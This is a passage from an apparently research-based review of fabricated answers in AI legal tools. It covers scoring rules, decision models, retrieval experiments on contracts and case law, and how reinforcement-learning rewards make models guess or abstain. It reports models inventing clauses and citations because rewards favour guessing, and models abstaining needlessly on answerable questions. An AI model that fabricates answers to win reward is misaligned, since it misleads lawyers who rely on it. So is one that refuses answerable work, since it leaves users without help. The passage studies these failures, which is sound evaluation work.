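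Suppose the correct holding is missing from 70% of the items that look like a particular item, and the model must report the probability that it is missing from that item. The table compares the Brier score with a naive rule, under which the reward equals the probability the model gave to the true outcome.

| Reported probability | Brier score if missing | Brier score if present | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average naive reward (higher is better) |
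|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | **0.70** |

For any reported probability *p*, the average Brier score is (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21, so the honest report of 0.7 does best. Under the naive rule, the model gains by claiming to be certain.

Calibrated probabilities need not be informative. In Demir's test, 31% of the items lack a correct holding, so a program that gave "none" a probability of 31% on every item would be calibrated for that option, but its forecasts wouldn't help distinguish those items from the rest. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a proper scoring rule measures both calibration and sharpness, which is roughly how far the forecasts depart from an overall average like that 31%.

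### Whether reinforcement learning made Jev cautious

TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, training data or reward, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence. Other developers have published their own versions of RLCD, which show how such training could work. In the version that *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* describes, each training item goes through four steps:

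1. The model produces a raw score for each option, which a formula converts into probabilities.
2. The program adds random noise to the raw scores, four separate times.
3. It grades each of the four noisy predictions with a combination of proper scoring rules.
4. It adjusts the model towards the noise that earned above-average grades.

The program also trains the model with cross-entropy, a standard supervised learning objective that penalises low probability on the correct answer. Cross-entropy corresponds to a proper scoring rule too, so it encourages honest probabilities without RL. To measure what RL adds, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which presents a family of open decision models, acknowledges that it has no such comparison for its 2- and 4-billion-parameter models, and that RLCD's contribution "is not measured".

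Demir had no version of Jev without the RL training either, so the 30.1% fabrication rate can't show what RL contributed. In principle, RL with a proper scoring rule should produce calibrated forecasts, but *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reports that in practice RL with automatically checkable rewards makes calibration worse.

Demir suggests that the two kinds of model fail differently because developers reward generative models for answering, but train decision models to give probabilities that match outcomes. This explanation fits Jev better than the other decision models. Pplx-decider and GPT-6 Luna Decisions fabricate answers to more than half of the unanswerable items, well above Gemini's rate. Calibration alone also doesn't make a model abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong. In the example above, the model answers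 A although it gives A only a 45% chance of being right. If its probabilities are calibrated, it will be wrong on 55% of such items.

Jev seems to fabricate rarely more because it abstains readily than because it detects missing holdings well. Demir measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen item without a correct holding gets a higher probability of "none" than a randomly chosen item with one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Jev scores 0.784, behind pplx-decider at 0.887 and d1-ultra at 0.856.

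### Thresholds and the cost of a wrong citation

A user of a decision model can reject the most probable option. Under a rule C. K. Chow proposed in 1957, summarised in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a system abstains when no option's probability reaches a set threshold. Demir instead applied a threshold to the probability of "none", much as the SQuAD 2.0 systems did.

Moving this threshold allows models to be compared at the same false-abstention rate. At Gemini's rate of 4.2%, pplx-decider recognises 57.7% of the items without a correct holding. Gemini recognises 62.2%, more than any of the four decision models at that rate. Both pplx-decider and d1-ultra recognise more of these items than each of the other five generative models when matched to that model's false-abstention rate.

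The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Demir uses a cost ratio, *k*, for the harm of a wrong citation relative to an unnecessary review, in which a person checks an item although the correct holding was on the list:

Total cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

For the item where the model gave A a probability of 0.45 and "none" 0.30, citing A has a 0.55 chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is 0.55*k*. Sending the item to a person has a 0.70 chance of being unnecessary, so the expected loss is 0.70. The system should therefore cite A when *k* is below about 1.3 and ask for a review when *k* is higher. This reasoning needs calibrated probabilities, since a model that inflated A's probability to 0.95 would make the citation look safe.

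Generative models can state a confidence too, but it may be far too high. In a pilot on 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna gave an average confidence of 0.91 to the holdings it picked when none was correct. Discarding answers with a confidence below 0.90 still reduced these errors about as much as checking them with a decision model did, but a user would need labelled examples to find the right cut-off.

### Requiring two models to agree

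Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model the same question repeatedly did little to improve accuracy on ContractNLI. Asking a different model worked better in Demir's test. Under the agreement gate, the system accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chooses the same option, and otherwise sends the item to a person. The results below cover 3,720 items, because Demir set aside the other 30% to tune thresholds for other ways of combining the models. The last three rows apply the cost formula per 100 items.

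| | Gemini alone | Gemini with the agreement gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary reviews | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Total cost, *k* = 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| Total cost, *k* = 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| Total cost, *k* = 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

The gate prevents nine wrong citations per 100 items but adds almost ten unnecessary reviews. It is worth using if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times the harm of an unnecessary review, as it surely does in a court filing. The second model adds only about 1% to the computing cost. A cheap pair can even beat a more expensive model used alone. GLM 5.3 Flash gated by pplx-decider gave wrong citations on 12.8% of items and cost about a ninth as much as Gemini.

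The 12.7% is an underestimate of the lawyer's workload because it excludes flagged items that had no correct holding. Demir counts those as correct outcomes. Judging by Gemini's abstentions on such items, roughly a third or more of all items would end without a citation under the gate.

Demir also tested a veto, in which the decision model can only block an answer, and an arrangement that reduces calls to the generative model by using it only when the decision model is unsure. At *k* = 5, some combination of the two models was best for every pair. At *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the items to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less. These values of *k* are illustrative because Demir knows of no study that has estimated the real ratio for legal research.

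### Training a small model on the same task

Demir also used supervised training to make two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough for a law firm to run on its own hardware. Both were trained on 10,000 CaseHOLD items from outside the test set, some of which again lacked their correct holding. One version learned from the correct labels, and the other learned to match Jev's probabilities without any labels.

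| Version of Qwen3-8B | Fabrication rate | False-abstention rate | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.8% | 58.1% | 43.6% | 0.658 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 31.2% | 24.6% | 63.8% | 0.777 |
| Trained on correct labels | 38.1% | 7.2% | 74.9% | 0.889 |

Before training, the model had a lower fabrication rate than any of the ten models in the main test, but only because it abstained on most items of both kinds. Training on correct labels cut the false-abstention rate from 58.1% to 7.2% and raised the fabrication rate from 21.8% to 38.1%. This removed about 1,850 false abstentions and added about 270 fabrications.

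The model fabricated more answers after training, but it also got much better at telling the two kinds of item apart, as measured by AUROC. A user who wanted fewer fabrications could lower the threshold for "none" and accept more false abstentions. Even without that adjustment, the trained version has a lower total penalty than the untrained one unless *k* is close to 10 or higher.

Training on correct labels also gave well-calibrated probabilities without RL. Demir's measure of calibration error sorts answers into ten groups by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of correct answers. Qwen3-8B's error fell from 0.504 to 0.023, below Jev's 0.056. The comparison favours Qwen3-8B because it was trained on 10,000 items of the same kind. Nobody outside TypeSafe knows whether Jev's training included anything similar. The Indian Express reports in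 *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions* that TypeSafe used only synthetic data.

The version trained on Jev's probabilities had nearly the same error rates as Jev and shared its tendency to abstain when the correct holding is on the list. Demir trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, ordinary imitation was enough to reproduce Jev's caution, so a firm that wants a similarly cautious model may not need RL, whatever role RL played in training Jev.

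## Whether retrieval tools reduce fabricated answers

Most of the contract tests described so far put the whole agreement in the model's input, but many legal products give the model only the passages a search returns. Search clearly helps models cite sources that exist, but it is less clear that it stops them from reporting clauses a contract lacks. In one experiment, more searching made that error more common.

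### Why a failed search looks like a silent document

Preda (2026), in *LLM-Orchestrated Iterative Retrieval for Contract Clause Extraction*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, built a search system for the 510 contracts in CUAD. The one-step version follows the usual design:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts every contract into passages of up to 4,000 characters and stores them in an index.
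2. A user asks, for example, whether the agreement between two named companies caps the supplier's liability.
3. The program ranks all the passages twice, once by the words they share with the question and once by similarity of meaning. It merges the two rankings and returns the five best passages.
4. The model reads the question and the five passages, then answers.

The third step returns five passages even if they match poorly. So the model may receive the same clauses about insurance, fees and indemnities whether the agreement has no cap or the search has missed one. A model that correctly replies "this agreement has no cap" in the first case will give the same reply in the second, where it is wrong.

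A single passage can prove that a contract has a cap, but proving that it has none requires reading every place where a cap could be, including the definitions and schedules. Preda's index splits a contract of 100,000 characters into about 26 passages, and one search gives the model less than a fifth of the contract.

How much an unsuccessful search proves depends on two things: the share of contracts that lack the clause (*a*) and the share of existing clauses that the search finds (*r*). If the model never mistakes another clause for a cap, then:

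Chance that there is no cap, given that the search found none = *a* ÷ (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*))

| Contracts without a cap | Search finds 70% of caps | Search finds 95% of caps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 89% | 98% |
| 20% | 45% | 83% |

With the weaker search, "no cap found" is fairly good evidence that a contract has no cap if caps are rare in the collection, but it is wrong more often than right if most of the contracts have one.

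Retrieved passages can also lead a model to answer when it should abstain. The search selects passages that resemble the question, so they tend to contain plausible wrong answers. This fits the finding by Muhamed and colleagues that models answered far more often when given ten passages that lacked the crucial fact than when given one.

### Legal research products in 2024

Vendors have promoted retrieval as a cure for hallucination. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw research tool. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested this claim on three products. Two of them, Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, search cases and statutes. The third, Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guides written by the company's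 lawyers. The researchers compared these products with GPT-4 without a search tool.

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test so they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general questions of law, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. In one, the user asks for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels.

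Magesh and colleagues counted a reply as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. This measure is broader than the fabrication rate because it includes errors on answerable questions. They counted a reply as incomplete if the product refused to answer, gave an irrelevant answer or made factual claims without citing anything.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Ask Practical Law AI on a similar share (slightly more than one in six) and Westlaw on 33%. But 62% of Ask Practical Law AI's replies were incomplete, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI and 25% for Westlaw. Among complete replies, about 21% from Lexis+ AI, 44% from Westlaw and nearly half from Ask Practical Law AI contained a hallucination. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but direct answers from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly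 more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

The false-premise questions are the closest to a test of unanswerable ones, and the products did better on them than on the other kinds. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the premise, while Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most of these questions. This is encouraging, but there were only 22 such questions, and some of the premises were so absurd that they were easy to spot.

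Another exchange shows how a search can contribute to a fabricated answer. When asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real but a different judge decided it, so a lawyer who checked only that it exists would have missed the error. The shared name "Luther" probably explains the match.

To find out what caused each hallucinated reply, Magesh and colleagues also compared it with the documents the product had retrieved. A reply could have several causes.

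| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reasoning about the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search would have addressed almost half of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only a fifth of Westlaw's. Westlaw often retrieved relevant text and then misread it. In one reply, it said a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the passage described an announcement by the defendant. The researchers partly guessed at these causes because they could see which documents each product had retrieved, but not which parts the model had received.

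The tests ran between March and May 2024, and the researchers noticed the products changing during them. The figures therefore don't describe what the two companies sell now. The questions were also deliberately difficult, so the rates aren't estimates of how often a lawyer would have encountered a hallucination in ordinary work.

### Newer models with and without web search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses many of the Stanford study's legal questions but tests general models instead of legal products. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both with and without web search. Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. *HalluHard* left out the Stanford study's false-premise questions, so its legal results provide little evidence about unanswerable questions.

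Each conversation has an opening question and two follow-ups that another language model writes. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. An LLM judge then takes up to five claims from each reply and looks up and reads their sources. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or can't be found, or if the source doesn't support the claim. For coding questions, the judge instead marks the whole reply as hallucinated if the code uses packages or functions that don't exist.

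| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Claude's average rate of fabricated answers, but almost all of the improvement came from questions about research papers and medical guidelines. On legal cases, the rate fell by about a quarter for Claude and rose by two percentage points for GPT-5.2. That rise is too small to mean much, since GPT-5.2's legal rate without search varied between 25.7% and 33.5% across three levels of reasoning effort, and was 46.4% with reasoning switched off. Still, these results don't suggest that web search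 solves the problem for law.

Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately, though only for the questions about research papers.

| | Wrong or missing source | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

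With search, both models cited a wrong or missing source for only about one claim in fifteen. But about half of GPT-5.2's claims and three in ten of Claude's still lacked support in the cited source. This was partly because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could find but not open, so they could cite a paper correctly without having read it.

The judge also agreed with human annotators less often on whether a source supports a claim (87.9%) than on whether the source exists (97.0%), in a sample of about 120 claims that included no legal ones. The resulting uncertainty is much too small to explain the gap between the two columns.

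With contracts, too, checking that a cited section exists is different from checking that it supports the answer. If a model cites Section 9.2 for a liability cap, a reviewer can confirm in seconds that the agreement has a Section 9.2, but has to read the section to find out whether it limits liability.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models abstained more often on the invented items. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training data, which encourage a guess, while an invented one leaves none. If so, this difference would probably help little with missing clauses, because the training data contains thousands of liability caps and nothing in the question "What is the cap?" looks invented.

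### Repeated searches for clauses that may be absent

Preda directly measured how search affects fabricated answers to questions about clauses that are absent from a contract. The thesis compares the one-step system with an iterative one, in which the model writes a search query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. The model can narrow a later search to one contract or follow a cross-reference to the definitions. After at most 35 searches, a final call to the model produces an answer from everything it has collected.

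The questions cover 38 of CUAD's 41 clause categories. A reply about an absent clause is correct only if the model says that the clause is absent and returns no text. When the clause is present, the model must say so and return some supporting text. Subtracting these accuracy scores from 100% gives the fabrication rate for absent clauses and the share of present clauses that the model missed. In a few of these misses, the model may have recognised the clause but returned no text.

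| | Fabrication rate, one-step | Fabrication rate, iterative | Missed clauses, one-step | Missed clauses, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 e4b, 5,427 questions | 30.2% | 25.0% | 33.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemma4 e4b, 1,000 questions | 30.0% | 23.2% | 34.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, the same 1,000 questions | 11.4% | 26.0% | 46.4% | 14.0% |

Iterative search reduced both fabrications and missed clauses for Gemma4 e4b, a small open model. For GPT-5-mini, it more than doubled the fabrication rate but cut the share of missed clauses by more than two-thirds. After one search, GPT-5-mini usually reported a clause as absent unless the evidence was strong, so it fabricated few answers but missed nearly half of the clauses that existed. More searches turned up more real clauses, but also more text that the model could mistake for one.

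Preda concludes that iterative search improves accuracy for both models, with GPT-5-mini rising from 71.1% to 80.0%. The gain depends on how many questions concern an absent clause. Half of the 1,000 questions do, compared with about 78% of the full pool of about 18,000. At that higher share and with the same error rates, GPT-5-mini would be less accurate with iterative search (76.6%) than with one search (80.9%). One search is more accurate for this model whenever more than about 69% of the questions concern an absent clause.

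The averages also hide large differences between clause types. Gemma4's fabrication rate rose from 15% to 59% on absent exclusivity clauses, and from 10% to 59% on absent clauses that leave a party's liability uncapped. Preda attributes this to the model collecting enough loosely related text to conclude that the clause exists. For example, if a model had a 2% chance of mistaking any one irrelevant passage for the clause, independently of the others, it would make at least one such mistake on about 10% of absent clauses after five passages and on about 64% after fifty.

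The thesis scores only the final reply, so it doesn't show which search returned the misleading passage. According to *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal systems that work in several steps, earlier legal hallucination benchmarks share this limitation.

Part of Gemma4's improvement may have come from finding the right contract. Every first search covered all 510 agreements, and the question named only the parties. The one-step system could therefore receive five passages from the wrong agreements, while the iterative system could find the right agreement and search within it. A lawyer who already has the contract open doesn't face this problem and might benefit less. Preda acknowledges that results on a single document could differ.

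Preda argues that a fabricated clause is the safer error in legal work because a lawyer can read the passage and dismiss it in seconds, whereas a lawyer who sees a false "absent" may stop looking. This argument is reasonable if the lawyer reads every passage the system returns. It is much weaker when the lawyer is searching for contracts that lack a clause. If the landlord's lawyer from the earlier example asks for leases without an environmental indemnity, a fabricated indemnity removes a lease from the list, and perhaps nobody will look at it again.

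### A model trained to search contracts

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model how to search. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a contract-search model with AgentTune, a software library from the company Lexsi Labs that they present in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their questions come from 90 CUAD contracts and need evidence from several passages. For instance, an obligation in one section might depend on "such rate", while the rate itself is given in another.

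The researchers first measured how often a search returned enough text to work out the answer. A single search returning eight passages did so for 68.3% of the questions, compared with 93.3% for perfect retrieval. The same kind of search found at least one relevant passage for 90.0% of the questions, so for about a fifth of all questions the model would receive some of the evidence but not enough to answer. This is arguably harder to recognise than a complete failure, because the passages are about the subject of the question.

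Lyngkhoi and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to search over several turns. They used GRPO, which scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same question. The reward favored correct answers, coverage of the relevant evidence, and few searches. On held-out questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 60.0% to 69.0%, and the average number of searches fell from 3.00 to 2.90.

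The trained model also searched better in three collections it had not seen in training. The share of questions for which the right document appeared among the results rose from 58% to 69% for ContractNLI, from 83% to 98% for privacy policies, and from 98% to 100% for merger agreements. These figures measure whether the search found the document, not whether the model answered correctly. The researchers describe this as an internal result, since the public version of the library includes neither the test program nor its outputs.

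None of this measures fabrication, because the contract-search study reports no test on unanswerable questions. The researchers removed such questions from their data. Automatic checks cut 5,361 candidates to 4,364, and a final check for answerability removed another 372. Wrong answers and abstentions also both count as failures under exact match, so the 31% of held-out questions that the trained model failed could be fabrications, abstentions or any mixture of the two.

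A few of the questions may be unanswerable by accident. Even with perfect retrieval, 6.7% of the questions were judged to lack enough evidence for the reference answer, either because the question was faulty or the check was wrong. A model that rightly abstained on such a question would get no credit under exact match.

Rewarding a model for using few searches could even be harmful when a clause is missing. If the clause exists, the model can stop at the first passage that contains it, so a well-aimed search saves time without making the answer worse. But to establish that a clause is absent, the model has to keep looking in less and less likely places. A model trained to search sparingly on questions that always have an answer may stop too early on those that don't. Lyngkhoi and colleagues could test this by running the trained model on the CUAD questions with empty labels.

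### When to search and when to read the whole contract

When a question concerns one contract that fits in the model's input, giving the model the whole contract removes the risk of a failed search. The model may still fabricate an answer. The models that Yadav and Gurugubelli tested had every CUAD contract in full and still reported clauses that weren't there, so even a perfect search probably wouldn't eliminate these errors.

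Retrieval is still necessary for case law and for contract collections too large to read at once. It works best when the answer exists and the model couldn't give it without retrieval, which is why citations to wrong or missing sources fell so sharply in Fan and colleagues' test. When the answer may not exist, a search system should record which parts of the document the model has read, so the user can tell whether a report of "no cap" is based on the whole agreement.

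## How the reward decides whether a model learns to abstain

Lyngkhoi and colleagues trained their contract-search model only on questions that had an answer, and rewarded it for answering correctly. This reward gives "the contract does not say" no more credit than an invented figure. Whether RL makes a model fabricate more or less depends largely on the training questions and the reward, and a short calculation predicts much of the effect. The experiments that test this prediction use questions from mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, not contracts.

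### When a guess pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models guess because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of guessing a liability cap correctly earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and on average it scores better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know".

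This argument is about scores and doesn't come from a training experiment. A developer who uses the same kind of score as an RL reward trains the model to guess. Retrieval tools don't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores higher on average than an abstention when a search finds nothing.

A developer can change the incentive by making wrong answers costly or by paying for abstentions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses *c* and an abstention earns *a*. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, then:

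- Average reward for answering = *p* − *c*(1 − *p*)
- Reward for abstaining = *a*
- Answering pays when *p* > (*a* + *c*) ÷ (1 + *c*)

With *c* = 1 and *a* = 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Raising *c* to 9 raises this threshold to 90%. In the plain test, *c* and *a* are both zero, so the threshold is zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each test question. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and it would lose *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the threshold. (For 75% the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.) A proper scoring rule requires the model to report a probability, whereas this scheme only requires it to make a decision that depends on one. The scheme assumes that the model can estimate its chance of being right, which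 training may or may not achieve.

### Paying for a correct abstention

The scheme above never counts "I don't know" as correct, even when the question asks about the liability cap in a contract that has none. A developer can therefore add unanswerable questions to the training data and give abstention on them a reward of 1, the same as for a correct answer to an answerable question. Every other response gets 0.

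Let *q* be the probability that the document doesn't contain the answer, and *p* the chance that the model answers correctly if it does. Abstaining earns *q* on average and answering earns (1 − *q*)*p*, so abstaining pays when *q* exceeds (1 − *q*)*p*, which is the same as:

*q* > *p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

At *p* = 0.8 the threshold is about 0.44. If the model assigns a 40% probability to the agreement having no cap, its expected reward is 0.40 for abstaining and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for naming a figure. It therefore names a figure, and fabricates in 40% of such cases. This reward encourages abstention but leaves the model less careful than most lawyers would want.

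The share of unanswerable questions in the training data also affects whether a model learns to abstain. If a model can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, it earns the most reward by always answering when 10% are unanswerable, and by always abstaining when 50% are. It can earn more only by learning to recognise when information is missing.

Some developers also penalise abstaining on an answerable question. If the penalty is *f*, the threshold becomes (*p* + *f*) ÷ (1 + *p* + *f*). With *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 1, the model should abstain only when it is at least 64% sure that the answer is missing.

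### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

These formulas give the behaviour that earns the most reward. To learn that behaviour, the model has to try it during training. GRPO, the method in most of the experiments below, handles each question in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example eight.
2. A program scores each answer.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. The result is the answer's advantage.
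4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the question asks for the cap in a contract that has none. Two of the eight answers abstain and get a reward of 1, while the other six give a figure and get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each abstention gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each fabrication gets about −0.58.

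| Abstentions among the eight answers | Advantage of each abstention | Advantage of each fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

If the model doesn't abstain in any of its eight answers to an unanswerable question, all eight scores are equal and it learns nothing from that question. This happens often with models that rarely abstain. A model that abstains 10% of the time will abstain at least once in 57% of groups of eight, but a model that abstains 1% of the time will do so in only 8%. Many developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning first, so that the model abstains often enough for RL to reinforce abstention.

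Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the size of the penalty when none of the answers is correct, as Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove in *EchoSpec*. Suppose two of the eight answers are abstentions that earn 0, and the other six are wrong and each lose *c*. The advantages are again +1.73 for the abstentions and −0.58 for the wrong answers, whether *c* is 0.1 or 9.

The size of the penalty still matters when some answers are correct. If two responses are correct, two abstain and four are wrong, the average score is 0.2 for *c* = 0.1 and −0.25 for *c* = 1. An abstention scores 0, so training discourages it in the first case and encourages it in the second, as the threshold rule predicts. But on questions that the model never gets right, a tiny penalty pushes it towards abstaining as strongly as a large one.

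Yang and colleagues saw this happen in models that search Wikipedia. With a penalty of 0.1, a model should abstain only when its chance of being right is below about 9%. But under ordinary GRPO, abstention rates on answerable questions reached between 61% and 79% within 50 training steps. Their remedy is to subtract the average score but skip the division, so that the size of the penalty affects training.

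### Training that pays only for correct answers

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide the clearest test of training without a reward for abstaining. They trained three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.1 model, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems using PPO, an older RL method that doesn't compare answers within a group. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but all the problems were answerable, so that reply never received a reward.

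All four models abstained less after RL training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. The other three models abstained on at most 1% of those problems after training. Shi and colleagues call this decline the "hallucination tax" of RL.

A similar loss occurs when the answer is missing from a document collection, which more closely resembles a question that a contract doesn't answer. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for an answer that exactly matched the reference and 0 for anything else. They tested it on questions for which they had removed every passage containing the answer. Within 100 training steps, the fabrication rate rose from 53% to between 86% and 97%, depending on the run.

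The model's abstentions before training were less useful than one would assume from the 53% rate. All the models that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so before training Qwen2.5-7B must have abstained on roughly 40% of the questions whose evidence was still in the collection. RL removed many of these unhelpful abstentions as well as helpful ones.

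*AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were made from. On average, the reasoning models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions was 24% lower. Both had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on other models' written reasoning. The paper is often cited as evidence that RL weakens abstention, but this figure, its best known, shows only that reasoning training can weaken it.

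A second comparison in *AbstentionBench* better isolates the effect of RL. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1, published a copy after each training stage: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and then RL on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Abstention improved during the first two stages for most kinds of question and got worse in the RL stage.

Questions that lack necessary context, the kind most like a question about a missing clause, were an exception. Abstention on these had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. A developer who wants a model to notice missing clauses may therefore have to correct the example answers as well as the reward.

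The reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. A model could write that a quantity was unknown and still give a definite answer, so a lawyer who saw only that answer would miss the doubt. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell.

### Adding unanswerable questions to the training data

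Shi and colleagues repeated their training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini had created these by deleting a necessary fact, making one vague or introducing a contradiction. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward of 1. The table gives fabrication rates on 246 unanswerable problems that people had checked, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of answerable school mathematics problems.

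| Model | Fabrication rate, ordinary RL | Fabrication rate, 10% unanswerable | GSM8K accuracy, ordinary RL | GSM8K accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 27% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98% | 10% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% | 25% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 80% | 80% |

For three of the four models, the change removed most of the fabrications but lowered GSM8K scores by two to five points. Scores fell further on harder competition problems, by up to ten points. When 10% of the problems were unanswerable, a model that couldn't recognise them would have earned the most reward by never abstaining, so these three models must have learned to recognise many of them. The smallest model abstained reliably only when at least 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

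Training on a larger share of unanswerable problems also reduced accuracy on answerable ones more. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. This fits the threshold rule. For a model that is right 55% of the time, abstaining earns more reward on average once the chance of a missing answer exceeds about 35%, so a model trained on this mix should abstain whenever it is unsure whether a problem is answerable. The model also saw only half as many answerable problems, which may explain part of the drop.

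Shi and colleagues don't report a false-abstention rate, and accuracy is a poor substitute for one. On GSM8K, an accuracy of 85% means the model abstained on at most 15% of the problems. But on a set of Olympiad problems, accuracy was about 23%, so the model could have abstained on as many as 77% of them.

After Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on mathematics, it abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are. They conclude that it learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. However, they didn't test it on answerable factual questions either, so it may instead have learned to say "I don't know" to anything that isn't a mathematics problem.

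### Abstain-R1 and the price of a false abstention

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) report both error rates in *Abstain-R1*. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, some of which were abstentions that explained what was missing. They then trained the model with GRPO on the mathematics problems from Shi and colleagues, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

On an answerable problem, the model earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. On an unanswerable problem, it earned 0.3 for abstaining, or 1 if it also named the missing information correctly. A small verifier model judged the explanation. Answers in the required format earned an extra point in either case.

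The test has about 2,900 questions from several fields, including medicine and reading comprehension.

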